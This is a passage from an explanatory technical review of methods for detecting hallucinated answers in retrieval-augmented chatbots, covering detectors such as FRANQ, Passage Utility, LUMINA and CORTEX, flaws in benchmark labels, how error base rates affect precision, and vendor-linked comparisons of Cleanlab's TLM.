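| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.224 | 0.519 | 0.532 (word overlap between samples) | 0.540 |
| Falcon 3B Base | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.464 (degree score) | 0.477 |
| Gemma 12B Instruct | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.261 (semantic entropy) | 0.283 |

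FRANQ beat the best single score on every model, but only by 0.008 to 0.022. The reported margin of error on each figure is 0.006 to 0.009, so the smallest lead could easily be chance. FRANQ's more useful property is that it did well on all four models, whereas the single score that did best varied by model and semantic entropy did poorly on Falcon.

FRANQ also had an advantage over the single scores because it used labelled answers and they did not. XGBoost, a general machine-learning method, used the same labels and took every available uncertainty score as input. It beat FRANQ on Gemma, at 0.301, but did worse than FRANQ on the other three models.

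Results on long answers were much weaker. Fadeeva and colleagues used 76 questions, 44 of them chosen from RAGTruth because they had produced the most hallucinations. Only 5 to 6% of the claims were false. FRANQ's PR-AUC was 0.140 on Llama 3B, 0.173 on Falcon 3B, 0.081 on Llama 8B and 0.090 on Gemma 4B. All four scores are above the chance level of about 0.06, but most of the claims that FRANQ flagged would still be true. P(True) reached 0.117 on Llama 3B, and maximum token entropy scored higher than FRANQ on Llama 8B, at 0.102.

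The long-answer results were also unstable. Fitting both branches on all the labelled claims, instead of separately, raised PRR from 0.208 to 0.401 on Gemma but lowered it from 0.184 to −0.047 on Llama 8B. Only about 25 of the 500 claims in the Llama 8B test were false, and the calibration set had about 15 false claims to divide between the two branches. Label errors also make the results less reliable. GPT-4o labelled the claims using web search, and people rechecked only those it had marked false or unverifiable. The final labels for Llama 3B's claims were 91% accurate, so wrong labels may have outnumbered false claims.

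### When the passages are irrelevant or false

Fadeeva and colleagues also damaged the retrieved passages on purpose. In one test they replaced half of them with unrelated passages, and in another they used the passages that GPT-4o had rewritten with plausible errors. The table gives PRR for short answers from Llama 3B:

| Detector | Half the passages unrelated | Half the passages false |
|---|---|---|
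| AlignScore alone | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| Answer probability without passages | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| FRANQ | 0.553 | 0.478 |

With false passages, AlignScore did slightly worse than withholding answers at random, as one would expect when the passages support many of the wrong answers.

FRANQ took the lead in the last column only after the researchers changed the method. In the faithful branch, they replaced semantic entropy with the probability the model gives the answer without the passages, because that worked best in this test. If a passage gives the wrong year for a famous battle, a model that has learned the right year will give the wrong one a low probability without the passage. But a developer would have to suspect false passages in advance to make this change, and it helps only with facts the model has learned. If the shop's model never learned that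 the limit is now 7 days, removing the old page will not reveal that "14 days" is wrong.

FRANQ runs faster than one might expect of a method with so many parts. Llama 3B took an average of 2.2 seconds to answer a question from Natural Questions, and FRANQ added 1.7 seconds. Fitting the calibration took less than a second. Obtaining labels is likely to take more work. Performance levelled off at about 120 labelled examples for short answers and peaked at about 300 for long ones. The long-answer version also needs token probabilities for an existing answer under a changed prompt, which are easy to get from an open model but not from every commercial service.

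### Predicting which passages lead to right answers

A passage can contain the right answer and still lead a particular model to a wrong one. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) train a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a given answering model. They call the prediction Passage Utility.

To make the training data, they gave the answering model each question with one passage at a time, for five passages. Qwen2-72B-Instruct compared each answer with the reference answer and set $a$ to 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. An NLI classifier supplied $e$, the degree to which the passage supported the answer. The utility of the passage is the average:

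$$v = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

Suppose the shop's chatbot receives the returns page and answers "14 days". The answer is right ($a = 1$) and well supported by the page ($e = 0.9$), so the page's utility is 0.95. If the chatbot instead receives a page about unopened goods and answers "30 days", the answer is equally well supported but wrong for this customer ($a = 0$), so the utility is 0.45. If it receives a page about delivery and gives the same wrong answer with little support ($e = 0.1$), the utility is 0.05.

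A small BERT-based model then learns to predict utility from the question and the passage. For any two passages $i$ and $j$ for the same question, where $i$ has the higher utility, the main part of the training loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (\hat{v}_i - \hat{v}_j)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero only if the prediction $\hat{v}_i$ exceeds $\hat{v}_j$ by at least the margin $m$. Another term trains the predictor to tell whether the model's answer was correct.

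For each new question, the predictor scores every retrieved passage, and the highest score becomes the confidence in the answer. This assumes that one useful passage is usually enough. The predictor never receives the answer, so its score, like semantic entropy, cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It also scores each passage separately, so it cannot detect when an old page and a new page contradict each other.

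Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested it on three answering models, each with five passages and 400 questions per dataset. WebQ consists of questions from Google's search suggestions. RefuNQ mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones about things that do not exist, such as "Who does the voice over in the Requirtion?" The table gives AUROC for detecting incorrect answers. Each cell has the figure for Gemma2-9B first, then Llama-3.1-8B, then Mistral-7B:

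| Questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Passage Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 / 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.78 / 0.82 |
| WebQ | 0.52 / 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.70 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 / 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.82 / 0.81 |
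| PopQA | 0.59 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.86 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 / 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.80 |

Passage Utility beat P(True) in 14 of the 18 comparisons and tied in one. Several of the gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03, which could be due to chance with 400 questions. But P(True) was a strong baseline, because its prompt included 20 worked examples and ten sampled answers. Passage Utility needs five passes of a much smaller model and no extra calls to the answering model.

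Passage Utility's clearest lead over P(True) was on RefuNQ, where it scored 0.81 on Gemma2-9B and P(True) scored 0.62. The predictor used there had been trained on SQuAD, so it had not been trained on invented names. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge both answers confidently and fails to judge its answer. The scoring may also have contributed, because they counted refusals as incorrect even though refusing is the right response to a question about something that does not exist. A method that rated a proper refusal as correct would therefore have been penalized.

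When the ranking part of the training used only the NLI support scores, and not the answering model's own successes and failures, average AUROC on the development questions fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for Gemma2-9B and by the same amount for the other two models. This is good evidence that support scores are a poor substitute for training on when a particular model goes wrong.

However, each model and dataset needs its own predictor. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD each have nearly 80,000 training questions, though the researchers often used only half. WebQ has about 2,500. When they applied the predictor trained on SQuAD for Gemma to other datasets, AUROC stayed at 0.82 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQ. P(True) also got worse when its worked examples came from SQuAD. The shop would probably have to collect a large set of its own questions with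 known answers, and retrain the predictor after changing the chatbot's model.

Passages on a similar subject can also mislead the predictor. When asked which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in 1888, Gemma2-9B answered "The Yellow Book" instead of *National Geographic*. None of the passages shown was about *National Geographic*, but they shared many words with the question, and their predicted utility was high.

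### Reading the model's internal activity

Some detectors try to measure directly how much an answer depends on the passages and how much on parametric knowledge. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) describes one of these, ReDeEP, which compares each generated token with the passage tokens that receive the most weight from certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. ReDeEP also measures how much certain feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store much of their knowledge, change the model's internal state. A token is suspect if it has little connection to the passages and these layers change the internal state a lot. The main difficulty is choosing the heads and layers, which takes a lot of tuning for each new model and dataset.

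LUMINA avoids that choice. To measure reliance on the passages, it replaces them with random documents and compares the model's next-token probabilities, $P$ with the real passages and $Q$ with the random ones. The distance between them is

$$E = \sum_{u,v} \bigl(P(u) - Q(u)\bigr)\bigl(P(v) - Q(v)\bigr)\, k(u,v)$$

where $k(u,v)$ is the similarity of two tokens, from 0 to 1. Suppose the returns page raises the probability of "14" from 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers that of "30" from 0.8 to 0.3. If the two tokens have a similarity of 0.8, $E$ is 0.10. The same shift between two near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.98 gives only 0.01, so changes of wording hardly count.

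To measure reliance on parametric knowledge, LUMINA converts the internal state at each layer into token probabilities. If the chosen token becomes likely only in the late layers, LUMINA takes this as a sign that the model added knowledge along the way. With $I$ for this second measure, the risk score of a token is

$$H = \lambda I - (1-\lambda) E$$

and the risk score of the answer is the average over its tokens.

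Yeh and colleagues tested LUMINA on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On HalluRAG, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, LUMINA's AUROC was above 0.9 for every model, up to 13 points higher than earlier methods of this kind. They also confirmed that the two measures behave as intended; for example, $E$ is higher for answers written with documents than for answers written without them. But the method assumes that the passages are correct and contain what the model needs. A chatbot that copies the shop's outdated page relies heavily on the passage, so its wrong answer gets a low risk score.

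Users of a commercial model cannot read its internal states. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running the finished answer through an open model twice, once with the passages and once without. At each token, it subtracts one internal state from the other, and a small classifier uses the difference to estimate whether the passages support that token.

A later token may depend on the passages only through earlier parts of the answer. For example, if the chatbot has already written that opened goods have a 14-day limit, it can work out a return date from that sentence. CORTEX therefore also gives the classifier the part of the difference that earlier tokens do not explain. Finally, it smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label, since people usually mark whole phrases as hallucinated.

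CORTEX's main advantage over other detectors is in locating errors within an answer. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, its average precision for single tokens (a form of PR-AUC) was 0.55 to 0.59, depending on which open model processed the answers. RAGLens, the best of the other detectors, reached 0.42 to 0.46. For whole answers, the two were close on RAGTruth (AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 for CORTEX and 0.88 to 0.90 for RAGLens), and RAGLens was ahead on HalluRAG with two of the three open models. CORTEX must be trained on answers in which people have marked the unsupported phrases, and few such collections exist. Furumai and colleagues do not intend it for judging claims from parametric knowledge, so it may mark true statements that the passages omit as errors.

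### Checking names and numbers

Many errors in RAG answers involve a single name, date or quantity. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check each of these separately. Their program extracts the names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and finds the best matching text for each one in the passages. It then measures how well the words match, how similar the meanings are, and how many of the numbers agree. It combines these measures into a score, giving the most weight to numbers when checking quantities and to wording and meaning when checking names, and subtracts a penalty if it finds a contradiction.

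A match may be a coincidence, so the program repeats the comparison after removing the best piece of evidence or removing punctuation and capitalization. A match that then disappears counts for less. The researchers use the resulting scores to mark unsupported names and numbers in training examples, then fine-tune a language model to add the marks itself.

On RAGTruth, the fine-tuned models detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.88 for Llama 2 13B. ReDeEP scored 0.78, 0.76 and 0.82, RAGAS 0.73 to 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.64 to 0.66. Picking out the faulty name or number was harder, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78. The program took about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT, but still took 37 seconds per answer on average.

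An answer can also have every name and number right and still be wrong, for example because it compares two numbers incorrectly. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the passages say that the mountain Masherbrum is 7,821 metres high and Khunyang Chhish is 7,823 metres high. The model copied both heights correctly but wrote that Masherbrum is taller. The detector flagged the answer, but one of the items it marked as unsupported was the figure of 7,821 metres, which is in the passages.

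## What do the benchmarks measure, and can their labels be trusted?

AUROC and F1 scores measure how well a detector's output matches the labels on a set of answers. If the labels are wrong, or the bad answers in the set are unlike the ones the shop's customers would get, the scores are a poor guide to how the detector would work in practice.

| Dataset | Source of the bad answers | What counts as bad | Source of the labels |
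|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Six models doing ordinary tasks | The context does not support a phrase | People |
| HalluRAG | Several models answering questions | A sentence is a hallucination | GPT-4o |
| TRIVIA+ | Three models answering questions | The context does not support a sentence | People, with several labels per sentence |
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA | The model under test | The answer does not match a reference answer | A program or a language model |
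| HaluEval | ChatGPT, instructed to answer wrongly | ChatGPT wrote it as a wrong answer | The instruction itself |

### Errors that models made unprompted

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth by giving 2,973 tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models. The models summarised news articles, described restaurants and bars from business data, and answered web search questions using three retrieved passages. Annotators with university degrees highlighted every unsupported phrase and marked it as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts. Annotators marked mistaken refusals to answer separately and did not count them as hallucinations.

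The annotators found errors in 31% of answers to questions but 69% of business descriptions, partly because a statement counts as a hallucination if the data leave a field such as outdoor seating blank and the model writes that there is none. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may therefore correlate with the label. By Niu and colleagues' counts, a program that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.68 on the whole collection. On the questions alone, a program that ranked answers only by which model wrote them would reach 0.73, because more than half of Llama-2-7B's answers contain errors but only about 5% of GPT-4's do. A detector trained and tested on answers from all six models may therefore owe part of its score to recognising which model wrote each answer.

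HalluRAG, on which LUMINA scored above 0.9, also contains errors that models made without being told to. The models answered questions using Wikipedia passages, some of which were irrelevant. Furumai and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, not people, labelled the sentences.

Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA supply questions and reference answers but no model answers. Researchers generate answers with the model they want to study, so the errors come from that model, whereas RAGTruth's come from models released in 2023. The labels show whether an answer is correct, not whether the retrieved text supports it. They can be wrong because a reference may omit other right answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses AmbigQA, a set of about 12,000 questions derived from Natural Questions that have several valid answers, depending on interpretation. If the model gives a valid answer that the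 reference lacks, the grading program marks it wrong, and a detector that correctly accepts it loses credit.

### Errors that models were told to make

Generating wrong answers deliberately takes less work than searching for them. *HaluEval* (2023) used ChatGPT to write wrong answers and then selected the difficult ones. Its question-answering part has 20,000 examples, half of them with wrong answers, and the contexts average only 344 characters. The paper acknowledges that the quality of these examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions.

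HaluBench, which Patronus AI released with its Lynx judge, combines examples from RAGTruth, HaluEval and four other sources. *Token-Guard* (2026) and Goh and colleagues describe those four:

- FinanceBench has questions about company filings, such as the 2015 net working capital of Kraft Heinz. The full set has 10,231 questions, of which 150 are openly available, according to *FinTral* (2024).
- PubMedQA has research questions based on medical abstracts, such as whether nine months of treatment is enough for tuberculous enterocolitis.
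- CovidQA has 2,000 questions and answers that biomedical experts wrote about scientific articles on Covid-19. Most require only a simple reading of the article.
- DROP has questions that require counting or comparing, such as how many touchdown runs in a football game measured five yards or less.

These sources are question sets with correct answers, so HaluBench's wrong answers had to come from elsewhere. *HalluClean* (2025) calls the examples "hallucinated", and *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* says a language model generated the responses. Neither paper specifies whether the mistakes were unprompted, so a developer should check this before treating HaluBench scores as evidence about natural errors.

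An average over HaluBench also hides large differences between its datasets. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Lynx classified 98% of CovidQA answers correctly, 88% of PubMedQA, 74% of FinanceBench and 65% of DROP. Patronus AI trained Lynx on data from all four, as *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* notes, so these figures may be too high.

### How TRIVIA+ was made

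Chen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, list seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

1. Models made the errors unprompted.
2. People verified the test labels.
3. The tasks involve long contexts.
4. The training labels contain realistic mistakes, since developers rarely have perfect labels.
5. The errors include both contradictions of the context and additions to it.
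6. Several models wrote the answers.
7. The questions cover several subject areas.

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined meets all seven criteria, and the fourth is the least often met. They built TRIVIA+ to meet all seven.

The collection takes its questions and passages from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO (a set of web searches), CovidQA and DROP. A large commercial model, unnamed for legal reasons, answered first. To find more errors, the collection includes only questions where that model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the same questions. The collection has 3,224 answers, 35% of them bad, and its contexts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions.

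The selection may leave out subtle errors, such as one wrong word in an otherwise correct answer. Chen and colleagues reply that detectors did about equally well on answers with almost no overlap and on those with slightly more. But both groups fell below the cut-off, so the comparison does not show how well detectors do on answers above it.

Eighteen trained annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (not bearing on the question). For a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more did so if the first two disagreed. For the rest, the researchers removed the least accurate annotators and collected three labels per sentence. A single unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. For example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right dates but counts as unfaithful because it adds that there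 were over 50,000 casualties, a figure missing from the passage. Annotators also had to label a claim as supported if the passage supports it, even if the passage is clearly wrong.

Labelling was difficult even for people. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For cases labelled by three people, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining several labels removes some of these errors, but a detector that matched the final labels perfectly would probably still be wrong on some cases.

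### What the detectors scored

Chen and colleagues tested six detectors on TRIVIA+, HaluEval, the questions in RAGTruth, and Dolly, a set of 100 labelled examples. The plain judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt. One variant added three worked examples, and another used an automatically improved prompt. Two versions of SelfCheckGPT compared each answer with three others, generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one version and by a small GPT-4 model in the other. The sixth detector was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on each dataset's own training labels. The first row gives the F1 of a program that flags every answer, calculated from the share of bad answers.

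| F1 | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, small GPT-4 model | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Plain judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Judge with improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
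| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on HaluEval's prompted errors but much worse on natural ones. ChatGPT was told to write HaluEval's bad answers, so a trained detector can probably learn to recognise their style without checking the passage. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's bad answers were separate from its good ones, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two were mixed together.

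The plain judge classified 81.5% of HaluEval answers and 80.6% of RAGTruth answers correctly, so the researchers' conclusion that prompted errors are easier to detect hardly holds for it. Its F1 was much lower on RAGTruth mainly because bad answers make up only about 18% of that test set, compared with 50% of HaluEval. Testing on prompted errors therefore overstates the ability of some detectors much more than others, which makes HaluEval a poor benchmark for comparing trained detectors with judges.

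On TRIVIA+, the plain judge had the highest F1. Niu and colleagues had found the reverse in their early tests on RAGTruth's questions, where a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 0.69 and the better of two prompted OpenAI models scored 0.46. Better models and a more careful prompt may explain the difference. The judge's lead is small, but Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector on the test data, which gave those two an advantage. SelfCheckGPT with Claude had the highest AUROC, at 0.795, followed by the fine-tuned detector at 0.777 and the judge at 0.766. The judge gives only a yes or no, so it cannot rank the answers it flags.

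### Long contexts

Every detector had a lower F1 on contexts over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50 for the fine-tuned detector, from 0.74 to 0.51 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude, and from 0.71 to 0.62 for the plain judge. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes a similar decline on PHANTOM, a benchmark made from US company filings.

Part of the fall in F1 on TRIVIA+ occurs because bad answers are rarer among long contexts (28%, compared with 40% for short ones), and F1 drops when bad answers are rarer. If the plain judge had the same recall (0.82, its overall figure) and the same false alarm rate in both groups, its F1 would still fall from 0.71 to 0.62, which is the whole observed drop. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT on long contexts. Both scored lower than that, so they did get worse. The fine-tuned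 detector also had less training on long examples, because the researchers left the longest 16% out of its training data.

Length made ReDeEP, the detector based on attention heads, run out of memory on 14 to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, even on a 95-gigabyte graphics processor. Its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.60 on TRIVIA+, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 on RAGTruth answers from all six models.

### When a language model writes the labels

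Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a language model label the answers instead. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects the results by replacing the human test labels in TRIVIA+ with the plain judge's labels, which agree with the human labels 75% of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
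| Judge with three examples | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge with improved prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.663 | 0.708 |

Two of the detectors now look excellent, although none of them changed. They use the same model as the labeller and much the same prompt, so they repeat its mistakes. If the labeller overlooks the word "opened" and marks "30 days" as a good answer, a detector built on the same model will probably overlook it too, and the test will count the missed error as a success. The plain judge would have scored 100%, because its own verdicts would have been the labels.

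F1 rose for the other two detectors as well, but their accuracy fell. The judge marked about 48% of the answers as bad, compared with 35% in the human labels, and a larger share of bad answers raises F1 on its own. Scores are therefore clearly inflated only for detectors that closely resemble the labeller. A test in which GPT-4o wrote the labels and GPT-4o-mini does the judging would be suspect. LUMINA does not use GPT-4o, so its HalluRAG scores are less likely to be inflated in this way, though they still measure agreement with GPT-4o.

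Labelling models also tend to make one kind of mistake more than another. *LEMON* (2026) extended RAGTruth to three newer models, using Qwen2.5-32B as the labeller. Its check of a sample found that the labeller's main error was flagging statements that were not hallucinations, and that it seldom missed a clear hallucination.

Mistakes by human annotators distort the results less. When Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the test labels with those of dissenting annotators, the plain judge's F1 fell only from 0.694 to between 0.65 and 0.68. Flipping a random 15% of the labels lowered it to 0.61. They suggest that people disagree mostly about borderline answers, on which detectors already make errors in both directions. Faulty training labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64.

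### Are RAGTruth and HaluEval mislabelled?

Goh and colleagues left HaluEval and RAGTruth out of Cleanlab's benchmark because they had found "significant errors" in the labels, but they gave no count or examples. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* leaves out the same two datasets for the same reason. This is not independent confirmation, because that study also appears on Cleanlab's website and its code is in Cleanlab's repository. Cleanlab sells one of the detectors in both comparisons, so the exclusions are hard to accept without published evidence.

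However, others have since found that RAGTruth is missing many labels. Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of its answers to create *ragtruth-plus-plus* (usually written RAGTruth++), which raised the number of highlighted phrases from 86 to 865, according to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for the whole test set of 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as before.

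Their review could have missed errors because two of the researchers examined only the 1,546 answers where a language model's labels differed from the originals. However, they checked 70 of the remaining answers and found the labels over 98% accurate, so they probably missed little. The greater risk is that the model's labels influenced the reviewers, who were also developing a detector based on language models. Some of the increase may also reflect stricter standards, since annotators can reasonably differ on whether a small inference counts as unsupported. Even so, two separate efforts found errors in the same direction, and a tenfold increase in highlighted phrases is too large to dismiss.

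The original annotators had agreed well, with agreement of 91.8% on whole answers and 78.8% on phrases, according to the Substack newsletter cobusgreyling. But annotators who agree can still have missed the same phrase.

Missing labels make good detectors look worse. If RAGTruth has 1.68 times as many bad answers as its original labels mark, a perfect detector would have a precision of about 60% against those labels, because the rest of its correct flags would count as false alarms. Missing labels can also change which detector appears better. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 in their detector, F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on their own relabelled set. Their relabelled set also includes business descriptions, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

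Chen and colleagues argue that some of HaluEval's labels may be wrong, because ChatGPT may have written a correct answer when told to write a wrong one, and some of the answers labelled correct may contain errors. This criticism is based on how the dataset was made, not on a published count of wrong labels. The fine-tuned detector's score of 0.996 does not refute it, because a detector that recognises the style of answers written on instruction could match the labels even where they are wrong.

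### Refusals and confident errors

Even accurate labels can group different kinds of failure together. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* audits 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors. Twenty-three said hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

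The difference matters when a test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The researchers ran existing methods on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without documents, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They then asked each question again with many different wordings and settings, and divided the wrong answers into three types. In the first, the model answered correctly at least once. In the second, it gave a wrong answer every time. In the third, it never answered correctly but admitted uncertainty at least once.

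Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave the highest average risk score to the cases with admitted uncertainty. When the prompts allowed the model to say that it did not know, these cases averaged 0.57 and the other two types averaged 0.42 each. The detectors missed half of the persistent errors. The exact gap between the averages is uncertain because the scores varied widely between detectors and the two models are small. But a detector can clearly get a good AUROC by flagging replies in which the model already says that it doesn't know, and the shop's customers don't need a warning about those replies.

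### How rare are errors in practice?

Benchmarks usually contain more bad answers than a working system produces, because their makers look for errors or create them. This has little effect on AUROC but a large one on precision. If a detector catches a share $R$ of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the good ones, and a share $p$ of all answers is bad, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,p}{R\,p + F\,(1-p)}$$

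Suppose the shop buys a detector that flags 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and runs it on 1,000 answers.

| | 35% of answers are bad, as in TRIVIA+ | 5% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 350 | 50 |
| Bad answers flagged | 280 | 40 |
| Good answers flagged | 130 | 190 |
| Precision | 280/410 = 68% | 40/230 = 17% |

In the second case, staff who review the flagged answers will find that five out of six are fine, and they may stop paying attention.

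A rate of 5% is realistic for a strong model. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of bad answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part ranged from 51.2% for Llama-2-7B to 4.4% for GPT-4. The true figures are probably higher because of the missing labels. But the commercial systems that Do Rosario and colleagues tested answered only 2 to 3% of questions wrongly. At a rate of 2.5%, the same detector's precision would be 9%.

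If 5% of the chatbot's answers are bad and the detector catches 80% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 4% of the good answers if half of its flags are to be right. The shop could check this on its own chatbot's answers, but 300 labelled answers would contain only about 15 bad ones, too few to estimate recall reliably.

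## Do combined detectors beat simpler ones?

Two studies compare a combined detector, Cleanlab's TLM, with simpler ones on RAG data, and TLM did better in both. TLM combines self-evaluation, agreement among sampled answers and probability measures. However, both studies have ties to Cleanlab, and neither tests TLM against its own parts. Other groups that tested BSDetector, TLM's published predecessor, and similar combinations found mostly small gains and sometimes large losses.

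### The two comparisons on RAG data

Goh and colleagues ran their comparison in September 2024 on four question sets: FinanceBench, PubMedQA, DROP and CovidQA. Sardana's 2025 study, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, uses the same four and adds FinQA and ELI5. FinQA has harder questions about financial reports, and GPT-4o answered them. ELI5 asks for simple explanations of complicated subjects, and an answer can be wrong because it oversimplifies. In both studies, the detectors had to find incorrect answers, and TLM and the rating prompt ran on GPT-4o-mini.

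The rivals differed. Goh and colleagues compared TLM with the rating prompt, G-Eval, several RAGAS measures, and a measure from the DeepEval package of how far an answer contradicts its context. Sardana compared it with the rating prompt and three trained models: Prometheus, HHEM and the 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx. Both studies plot AUROC in charts and describe the order of the detectors in words:

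| Questions | Goh and colleagues | Sardana |
|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | TLM first; apart from the rating prompt, most others were little better than chance | TLM and the rating prompt on top |
| PubMedQA | TLM first; the rating prompt, RAGAS faithfulness and the DeepEval measure were moderately good | TLM and Prometheus on top |
| DROP | TLM first, then a modified RAGAS and the rating prompt | TLM first, then the rating prompt; the others were of little use |
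| CovidQA | TLM first, then RAGAS faithfulness; the others were far behind | TLM first, then Prometheus and the rating prompt |
| FinQA | – | TLM and the rating prompt on top |
| ELI5 | – | TLM and Prometheus on top, though neither was very accurate |

TLM was first or joint first every time, but its closest rival varied. The rating prompt, which needs a single call to GPT-4o-mini, tied with TLM for first on both sets of financial questions, and Prometheus tied with it on medical abstracts and simple explanations. A developer who knew which rival suited the subject might therefore do about as well without TLM, but TLM would be safer for a developer who didn't know. Bouchard and Chauhan's tuned combination was similarly useful mainly because it avoided a bad choice.

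Neither HHEM nor Lynx was among the top detectors on any dataset. Lynx was tested only on FinQA and ELI5, because Patronus AI had trained it on the other four datasets. The comparison also favoured detectors that judge correctness, since HHEM, Lynx and RAGAS faithfulness only check whether the context supports an answer.

RAGAS often failed to return a score. Many FinanceBench answers are a bare number such as "$2850.00", and its faithfulness measure often returned an error because it could extract no statement to check. It failed on 83.5% of the answers in FinanceBench, 58.9% in DROP and 21.2% in CovidQA, but only 0.1% in PubMedQA, where answers are more often sentences. Goh and colleagues modified RAGAS to add a full stop to any answer without one. This version scored every FinanceBench answer, but detection there hardly improved. These faults are in the 2024 software, and later releases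 may have fixed them. Still, the shop's chatbot could easily answer "14 days" with no full stop, so a team should count how often its detector returns no score.

Older language models may also partly explain the plain RAGAS results. The study says every method used GPT-4o-mini, but it also lists the switch to GPT-4o-mini among the changes in the modified version.

Another RAGAS measure, answer relevancy, was mostly useless for detecting hallucinations because most wrong answers from modern models are still on topic. A language model writes three questions that the answer would fit, and the program measures how similar they are to the real question. "You have 30 days to return opened headphones" produces questions close to the customer's, so it gets a high score despite being wrong.

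### Interests, and a missing test

Goh and colleagues work for Cleanlab, which sells TLM. The paper version of the second study lists only Sardana, of San Jose State University, as an author, but the version on Cleanlab's blog also lists Jonas Mueller, who co-wrote the first study.

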